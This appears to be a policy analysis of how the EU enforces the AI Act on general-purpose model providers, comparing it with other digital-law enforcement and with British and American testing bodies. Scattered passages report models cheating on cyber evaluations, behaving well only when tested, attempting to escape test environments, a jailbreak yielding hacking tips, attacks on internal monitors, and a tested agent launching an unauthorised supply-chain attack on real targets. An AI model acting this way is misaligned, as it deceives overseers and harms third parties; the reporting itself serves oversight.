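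In the latest figures, from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the share of listed models with a summary fell from 66 percent in August to 63 percent in December. The number of summaries doubled over that period, but the number of missing ones more than doubled. All 46 missing summaries are for models from companies that signed the whole Code, and 14 are for Google models. Google often covers a family of models with one document, so it may think it has complied. The lab's list also seems to omit some companies that didn't sign, such as Alibaba, so signatories don't necessarily comply less often than other companies.

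One of the missing summaries is for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the July break-in. OpenAI published one for Sol's sister model, Luna, which might meet the legal requirement if Sol is only a variant of Luna.

The quality of the summaries has hardly improved. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of box-ticking. For example, many say they used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher can't check whether its articles were in it. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, released after enforcement began, got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as its summary for GPT-5.5.

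Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete summary would leave out how and why a company chose its data.

Enforcement may have affected Chinese companies most clearly. In August the lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries. None of the four signed the Code, but some of the Commission's August letters went to companies in Asia. Meta, which refused to sign, also publishes summaries, and their grades are close to Anthropic's. For this duty, the law and the letters seem to have mattered more than whether a company signed the Code.

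### What companies promise in their frameworks

The safety duties are harder to judge because the public sees so little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Both companies have signed the Code. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores show how far AI companies are from what risk specialists consider normal elsewhere. A low score doesn't prove a breach of the Code.

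The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their frameworks. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Code of Practice | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Grade for safety framework |
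|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | C | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | Not signed | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Signed | F | – | F |

The grades offer little evidence that signing changed conduct. The top three companies signed, but they were already leading before they did. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, was the only one whose grade rose. Mistral signed everything but came last and had no published framework.

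Nine companies are too few to support statistical conclusions, and the evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine anyone. The institute also campaigned for the rules on these models. It based its indicators for frameworks on SaferAI's, and Stelling and most of her co-authors work at SaferAI, so neither study independently confirms the other.

The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the grades. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that it had been using a model widely inside the company before outside testing finished. This may not breach the Code, which requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market and allows lighter tests earlier. But testing in that order is a bad idea if the danger is a model escaping during internal use.

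The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's change came after the Code, since its earlier framework was still in force in November 2025. The Code makes no exception based on competitors' actions, and a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But the company decides what is acceptable, so the AI Office would have to challenge its criteria.

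Such changes are easy to miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the changes that mattered, the company's account of the revision didn't clearly disclose the change. The figure falls to 30 percent if vague mentions count as disclosure. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

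An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the revisions also predate the Code. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but the company sends it to the AI Office and needn't publish it, so the office may know about changes that the public doesn't.

### Did Brussels cause the changes?

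Much of what the Code requires was already common among the leading companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a late draft with companies' existing documents and, for most measures, found something similar at five or more companies. A company can therefore follow much of the Code without changing anything.

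The timing of the frameworks supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared them with the Code. Anthropic's dated from May and OpenAI's from April, both before the Code was published in July. But xAI published its framework on 20 August, three weeks after agreeing to sign the safety chapter. The Code could help a company that is behind, like xAI, catch up with the leaders, although xAI's overall grade has since fallen.

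Siméon Campos of SaferAI predicted in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that there would be a "significant effect by mid-2026". He was right about the documents companies publish. Several released fuller frameworks as the deadline approached, and Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code two days before the deadline.

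The Code's influence should be easiest to see in requirements that companies might not have chosen themselves. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Google DeepMind, which signed, has added manipulation to its framework. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised Meta, which didn't sign, for not testing for it. This difference is what one would expect if the Code influenced companies, but with only two companies to compare, it could be a coincidence.

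California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a serious rival explanation for providers' compliance. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), it covers developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and justify any material change within 30 days.

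Anthropic's separate compliance framework looks like a response to California's law. Its first version dates from December 2025, and Zhu found that its promise about changelogs follows that law almost word for word. It will be harder to tell which rules prompted other documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text that companies can copy, draws mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on the Californian law, and a company that used it would satisfy much of both.

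New York's RAISE Act is a weaker explanation for what companies did in 2025, because the governor did not sign it until that December. It may have encouraged them to write fuller frameworks in 2026.

Training data offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because California also requires its disclosure under a law that took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published statements under that law the same month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). By then, neither had published the EU summary, though that duty had begun five months earlier. California asks for much less detail, so its statement was easier to write. But both companies were clearly able to describe their training data, and they left the EU summary until the Commission could punish them.

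Mistral's case shows what EU law achieved without California's, which probably didn't apply because the company's revenue was too small. By June 2026 Mistral had signed the Code but published no safety framework, though it may have sent one to the AI Office in confidence. The only visible change was that it published its training summaries around the start of enforcement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that it was too early to assess how the new laws affected companies' risk management. Their effect on training summaries can now be assessed, but it is still too early to assess their effect on safety testing.

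### What outsiders can check

The November open letter to the European Council complained that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Some of these declarations are much easier to check than others.

| What the provider declares | What an outsider can check | What the AI Office can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A rough estimate from the chips and the time | Usage logs and invoices |
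| Test results | Repeat tests on the released model | Full records, and tests without safeguards |
| Safeguards against misuse | Whether users can get around them | What the company's monitoring caught, and when |
| Protection of the model from theft | Almost nothing | Security reviews and access to infrastructure |
| Who is responsible for risk | Published names and committees | Minutes, budgets and staffing |

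Computing power is probably the easiest to check, because training a large model takes a huge number of chips. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 4 × 10^25 in 60 days, four times the threshold for systemic risk. If a company with that cluster declared less than 10^25, its run must have lasted under 15 days, and electricity bills would show whether it had. Outsiders rarely know how long a run lasted or how busy the chips were, so their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which matters only for models close to the threshold.

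Test results are harder to check because, although anyone can repeat a test on a released model, its safeguards may hide what it can do. Under the Code, companies therefore commit to giving some independent evaluators, chosen by criteria the companies set, free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, a company can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by only 30 working days.

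The five random samples in a model report can easily miss rare behavior. If a model tried to break out of its test environment in 2 percent of runs, five samples would have a 10 percent chance of including such a run, and 100 samples would have an 87 percent chance. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and a company must provide, without being asked, any run that is important for understanding a risk. The office should probably pick the runs itself from a complete list, because otherwise it has to trust the company that the samples are random.

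Some claims would be hard to verify even with access to every record. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that observing a model's behaviour isn't enough to establish what the new laws require companies to show. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The AI Office's own testers face this problem as much as the companies do.

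Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let the office compare companies without telling them what to choose. Hungary wants to go further and put EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer rigorous third-party assessment, which would also spare a small office some of the work. Brundage can press the idea as a member of the scientific panel.

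### Conduct or paperwork

So far, the experts who wrote the Code have clearly shaped what companies write, and perhaps which risks some companies study. There is no public case of a company delaying a model or adding a safeguard only because the Code required it. Meanwhile, several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. Written risk thresholds are still useful because the AI Office can hold companies to them, but the office has to read the documents and object when a threshold is too vague.

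The model reports could show whether the standards affect decisions. Under the Code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. If the standards do affect decisions, some models should fail their first assessment. The AI Office could publish how many reports describe such a failure and what the company then changed, without naming the companies. If dozens of reports on increasingly capable models described no failures, the companies would probably be setting their thresholds to fit models they had already decided to release.

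Outside evaluators could also supply evidence without the AI Office's help. They know whether companies gave them more time and fewer restrictions after August 2026 than before, and whether any company changed a model because of their findings. If Mistral or another company not covered by California's law began giving evaluators such access, the EU's rules would be the most likely reason.

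## Whether the Commission is willing to use its powers

The European Commission has fined Apple, Google, Meta and X under its newer digital laws, and it fined Google while Washington was threatening retaliation. It is therefore sometimes willing to punish American companies, but a fine usually takes two years or more, stays far below the legal maximum, and often arrives long after investigators have worked out what the company did wrong.

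For comparison, the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the largest tech companies. National regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under all three laws, the regulator issues provisional findings or a draft decision before it fines anyone. A shortage of staff should cause delays before that point, while the regulator is still gathering evidence, whereas reluctance to impose fines should cause delays afterwards, when it has the evidence and must make a final decision.

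| Law | Company | Case opened | Months to provisional findings | Further months to the fine | Fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | X | December 2023 | 7 | 17 | 120 |
| Digital Services Act | AliExpress | March 2024 | 15 | 13 | 550 |
| Digital Markets Act | Apple | March 2024 | 3 | 10 | 500 |
| Digital Markets Act | Meta | March 2024 | 3 | 10 | 200 |
| Digital Markets Act | Google | March 2024 | 12 | 16 | 890 |
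| GDPR (Ireland) | WhatsApp | December 2018 | 24 | 8 | 225 |
| GDPR (Ireland) | Meta | August 2020 | 23 | 10 | 1,200 |

In four of its five cases, the Commission spent longer on the second stage than the first. This suggests hesitation but doesn't prove it, because the company needs time to read the file and reply, and lawyers have to write a decision that will withstand a court challenge.

At these speeds, a case against OpenAI that opened in January 2027 would end in a fine between February 2028 and May 2029.

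### Platforms

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for the AI Act's rules on models, because it makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X was the first company the Commission fined under the Digital Services Act, after a two-year investigation. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks, which could expose users to scams. TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* adds that X also kept an inadequate archive of its advertisements and didn't give researchers the data it was required to share.

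None of this was hard to detect from outside. Virkkunen had also promised 200 people to enforce this law, nearly three times the staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units. Even if the Commission filled only some of those posts, a shortage of investigators is a poor explanation for the 17 months between the provisional findings and the fine.

The Commission has since imposed larger fines on two Chinese-owned marketplaces. It fined Temu 200 million euros, and in July 2026 it fined AliExpress 550 million euros for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The amounts alone don't show that the Commission punishes companies more heavily when no American president will object, because allowing sales of dangerous goods is also worse than selling a misleading badge.

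The Commission does follow up its fines. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the law, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports, although X is still fighting the fine in court. It accepted Temu's plan in October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) says Temu promised, among other things, a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. A similar plan from an AI company would be more useful than the fine, if somebody at the AI Office could judge the metrics.

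The Commission can also act quickly. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a scheme that rewarded TikTok users for watching videos, because it feared the scheme was addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme within two days, and 105 days after opening the case the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw it binding. This took a credible threat but few staff. An AI company might give up a minor feature just as easily, but it would fight much harder to keep its main model on the market.

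A newer case against Meta is better evidence for those who worry about capacity. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta didn't properly assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk reports.

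Cases under Article 55 of the AI Act would often look like this one, in which a company assessed a risk but did it badly. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach provisional findings about advertisements that anyone could see. It will be harder to show that a laboratory didn't search properly for a hidden ability in its model, and the AI Office has fewer people to do it.

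### Three cases that began together

The Commission opened its Digital Markets Act cases against Apple, Meta and Google in the same month, with the same team. It had planned for about 80 staff to work on the Act. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months but took 28 months over Google.

The size of the team can't explain that gap by itself, but the Google case was also more complicated. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the decision on Google's search engine runs to 153 pages and covers nine services. Officials also had to assess changes that Google was offering. Trade talks with the United States took place during the same period, and outsiders can't tell how many of the extra 15 months were due to them.

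The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) divides the fine into €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search and €430 million for restrictions in its app store. The decision was mild in other ways. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) says the Commission built in an "off-ramp" by praising the changes Google had proposed. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) says Google got 60 days to comply, after which it risks periodic penalties. The Commission cannot impose periodic penalties on providers of AI models.

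The fine came to less than 0.3 percent of Alphabet's turnover, while the law allows up to 10 percent. If the Commission fined an AI company with a turnover of 20 billion euros at the same fraction of the maximum, about 3 percent, the company would pay 18 million euros of the 600 million the AI Act allows. A company that could save 40 million by cutting its safety tests short would still gain financially, even if it were certain to be fined, so deterrence would depend on the order to change its conduct.

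### What happened in Ireland

Under the GDPR, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the EU country where it has its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, TikTok and many others, that is Ireland. The law applied from May 2018, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission didn't fine a large American technology company until December 2020, when it fined Twitter 450,000 euros. The Irish regulator had about 110 staff at the end of 2018 and about 200 five years later, so a staff shortage probably explains part of the early delay.

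It doesn't explain the size of the fines. Regulators in other countries can object to a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national regulators, settles the dispute. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between 30 and 50 million euros. The Board told it to reconsider, and the fine rose to 225 million. When Meta sent Europeans' data to the United States unlawfully, Ireland proposed no fine at all. The Board insisted on one, and Meta was fined 1.2 billion euros, the largest fine under the law up to then.

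The Board used its power to overrule Ireland and changed Ireland's proposals, working from the same facts in the file. More investigators in Dublin wouldn't have changed them. Under the AI Act, no body has a similar power to overrule the Commission on general-purpose models, since neither the AI Board nor the scientific panel can make it impose a fine.

### Pressure from Washington

After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office accused the EU of discriminating against American companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named several European companies that do business in America, including DHL, SAP and Mistral AI. If the Commission fined OpenAI, Washington could therefore retaliate against Mistral, the EU's best-known AI developer.

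In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, quotes him and discusses how the US could retaliate if the talks failed. Section 301 of US trade law lets the president respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs or other sanctions. On 21 July, Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) reported that members of Congress wanted Trump to use it against both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

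The Commission fined Google two days later, so it must have known what the reaction would be. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices, promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). *La UE impulsa una avalancha de multas contra las grandes tecnológicas* (Fageda, 2026) describes several EU penalties within days and threats of more.

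Such threats carry weight in Brussels because the EU exported about 530 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on that trade would come to 5.3 billion euros a year, six times the fine on Google. American importers would pay the tariff first, but European exporters would lose sales, and carmakers and winegrowers would complain to their governments about being hurt by a dispute over search results.

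By late November the threat had done less harm to the EU than Trump's post suggested. The US trade representative's office proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, but over excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital fines (USTR, 2026). According to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the proposed rate for the EU is 15 percent, the same as the ceiling in the July 2025 trade deal. Washington will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027, and the tariffs may take effect in February or March. The Commission may be deciding in the same weeks whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

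The clearest known case of trade policy delaying a fine comes from ordinary competition law. In early September 2025 the Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising technology, and press reports said that its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected. The Commission announced the fine, a large one at 2.95 billion euros, later the same week. American pressure may also have contributed to the small fines and generous deadlines in other cases, but nobody has shown that it did.

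In September 2026 the US Justice Department also applied to support X's court case against the fine. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was enforcing its law "with a solid case" and would defend it. If the US government supported a similar case by OpenAI, the AI Office would need better lawyers and stronger evidence, so political pressure would also take up some of the Office's capacity.

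### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act itself offers another test, because the Commission proposed to postpone parts of it. It published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, after companies and member states had complained that the technical standards weren't ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The final law changed these dates:

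| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
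| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The law also relaxed some duties permanently. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it, fewer product features count as safety components, and machinery makers mostly follow their own sector's safety law.

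The relief went mainly to the many ordinary businesses that make or use high-risk systems. The providers of frontier models, most of them American, got no extra time to meet their duties on models. Those with chatbots or image generators already on the market did get four more months to mark AI-generated content. Complaints from European industry therefore seem to have influenced lawmakers more than fear of the US government did, though the missing standards were a real problem and not only an excuse.

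One change does weaken the Commission's power over models. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the amended text drops that option. The Commission might have used it to make the Code matter more to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Support had shrunk by the final vote in June 2026, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

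#### More work for the AI Office

The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts.

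If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the office to step in. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it won't act. The scientific panel would benefit from the same right to a reply when it issues an alert.

Under the amended Act, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Act gives no number, so a court could hardly enforce this requirement. The preamble calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with deep technical knowledge, yet the jobs the Commission advertised the same month were contract posts lasting six years at most.

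Lawmakers did give the office one new source of money. When a company breaks the rules on AI systems, the office can recover the full cost of supervising that company, including staff. It has no such right for models, which are probably more expensive to supervise.

### Cheap signals and costly ones

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. Her remarks went well beyond her spokesperson's statement that month that the EU already had everything in place.

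Von der Leyen's speech calling for a slower pace doesn't commit the Commission to anything in a particular case, and the AI Act gives it no power to slow down the industry as a whole. But having given the speech, she will find it harder to cite competitiveness as a reason not to act if the AI Office brings her strong evidence against a model.

The fine on Google is better evidence of resolve, because the Commission knew it could suffer for it. Virkkunen, who is also responsible for the AI Act, signed the search decision herself. However, by early December the Commission had only asked questions about the July break-ins and had not opened proceedings. Four months is a short time by the standards in the first table, so this isn't yet a sign of timidity.

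### Promoting AI and policing it

The AI Office sits in a department whose other job is to help Europe build and use more AI, which could affect enforcement. If the Office ordered an American model withdrawn, European companies would lose a tool, while the department wants them to use more AI. An order against Mistral would hurt a company that European leaders treat as a national asset. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took part alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton when EU leaders met in Dublin in November to discuss the AI industry and its risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026).

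Political pressure can influence enforcement even if nobody gives inspectors direct instructions. Officials know what their commissioner will have to defend in public, and may quietly choose the cases that cause the least trouble.

In its negotiating position on the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted the Act to ask the AI Office to promote innovation and competitiveness, as well as fundamental rights, in its enforcement work. Lawmakers left this out of the paragraph on resources that they added to the Act. That was wise, because a company could have quoted the wording in court to challenge any strict order.

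Having one department both promote the industry and enforce the rules has advantages. Officials who fund AI research meet the people who build models, and may hear about new techniques early. The department also promotes Europe's digital industry while enforcing the Digital Services Act, and it still fined X. But X isn't European, and the Commission doesn't need it for its industrial plans. A better test of the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules would be how it treats Mistral, a European company that still had no published safety framework in June.

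### An independent agency

In its June 2023 position, Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent body with its own legal personality. The Office instead became a directorate of the Commission, and the Commission must consider by August 2029 whether a separate agency is needed.

The main argument for a separate agency is that its director couldn't drop a case in exchange for lower tariffs on cars. An agency could also have its own budget and charge fees, and the people who assess dangers wouldn't report to someone whose success depends on selling more AI.

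The Irish case is the best argument against expecting too much from an independent agency. Ireland's regulator was independent by law, but other regulators still had to push it to impose its largest fines. Independence protects officials who want to act, but it doesn't make reluctant officials willing to. An agency probably wouldn't solve the pay problem either, because EU agencies generally use the same staff rules as the Commission.

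Creating an AI agency would also take years. The Commission proposed the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and it will start supervising financial firms directly only in 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in 2029 would start supervising companies in 2036. EU case law also limits how much political discretion lawmakers can give an agency. An AI agency could safely decide whether a company had skipped a required test, but judges might object if it alone decided whether Europe should do without a model.

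An easier reform would separate the scientific assessment from the decision on how to respond. The European Food Safety Authority publishes its assessment of a risk, and the Commission then decides what to do about it. If the AI Office's testers had to publish their conclusions in the same way, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, the Commission could still refuse to act. But it would have to do so in public, and the scientific panel's members could comment on its reasons.

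### Telling fear from overwork

The missing training summaries are a good test of the Commission's willingness to act, because spotting a missing document requires no technical testing. The Commission would first have to decide whether one summary can cover a whole family of models, but a lawyer could draft that answer in a few days. If the same summaries are still missing in August 2027, and the Commission has neither ordered anyone to supply them nor explained why it doesn't need to, a lack of testers won't credibly explain its inaction.

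If the Commission lacked capacity rather than will, it would open cases promptly but take years to reach provisional findings, or the Court would annul its decisions because the tests were weak. A staff shortage also couldn't explain unequal treatment, such as fining a Chinese company for withholding test results but not an American company that withheld the same ones.

The strongest evidence that the Commission is unwilling to use its powers would be months of inaction after an evaluation by the AI Office's own staff found a serious danger in a popular model. Under the present rules, the public might never learn that the evaluation existed.

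## What expert bodies achieve without binding law

Skill and good relations have given testers early access to AI models, but it took legal force to get models off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute can't fine an AI company or order it to do anything, yet it published test results for Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took five months to get a version it could test. In the United States, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline within hours, but the government's own model testers seem to have had little say in that.

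### Britain's testers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute (AISI) in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast their models were improving. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, puts its staff at roughly 100. That figure probably covers only technical staff, because AISI says it has more than 100 of them and lists its policy and operations teams separately. The institute has £66 million (about $88 million) a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

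Most of the institute's staff can earn no more than £145,000, about $195,000. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, which a government can't count on. But the cap is well above AI Office salaries, and the institute can hire foreign citizens, while the AI Office can normally hire only EU citizens. For example, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a red team at the institute, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

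Companies voluntarily let the institute test models before release. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others, and several of its leaders have backgrounds in the industry. Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. These connections probably help the institute get access, but they are also a good reason to make its results public so that others can check them.

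In 2026 AISI measured the hacking skills of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that two recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that a model looks more capable when testers let it use more computing power. Anyone reading a company's test results needs to know this, because a low limit on computing power can make a dangerous model look safe.

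The institute has even run attacks on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models, and it published early lessons on 23 July. A month later, the European Commission wrote to companies to ask about their monitoring.

The clearest public case of the institute changing a provider's safeguards involves OpenAI. In spring 2026 Davies's team got past the protections on the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and persuaded it to give hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the New York Times. This is the tester's own account, and it doesn't cover what OpenAI changed or whether the fix worked.

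The institute couldn't have forced OpenAI to act. It has no regulatory power, so it can't insist on seeing a model, demand documents or delay a launch. According to the New York Times, the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies explain only some of their methods. The institute can publish a bad result or tell ministers about it, but it keeps much of its research private.

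Skilled testers can also cause accidents. During a routine cyber test, the institute's AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In that incident, Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others install. The institute itself disclosed this and tightened its test environment, but said on 1 October that it still had work to do.

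The institute's findings do reach ministers. In a statement to Parliament, the AI minister cited its finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In October the government announced AI security measures that included changes to legislation and new incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Later that month, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

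### The American center and the voluntary framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Early in President Trump's second term, it began informally testing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for hacking skills and the ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

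Its leadership has changed repeatedly this year. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall left after three months, and the director of its parent institute has been its acting head since.

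The center has also stopped publishing its research. On 30 June a Republican senator asked the White House to let it resume, after reports that officials had told it to stop releasing its test results (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Some of its work still came out in July, when the British institute posted the two bodies' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

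By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people hope this will bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that politicians will soften its findings to please the industry. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the center in law. This would make the center harder to abolish but might not give it more freedom to publish.

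The main American arrangement for access to models before release gives the decisive role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. Under an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, the director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking skills. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out these terms.

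Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and help choose trusted partners who get the model early. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond, and that a company will find it hard to contest a decision based on classified evidence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret.

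The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company is formally free to refuse to take part. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could act in other ways.

### How two models went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

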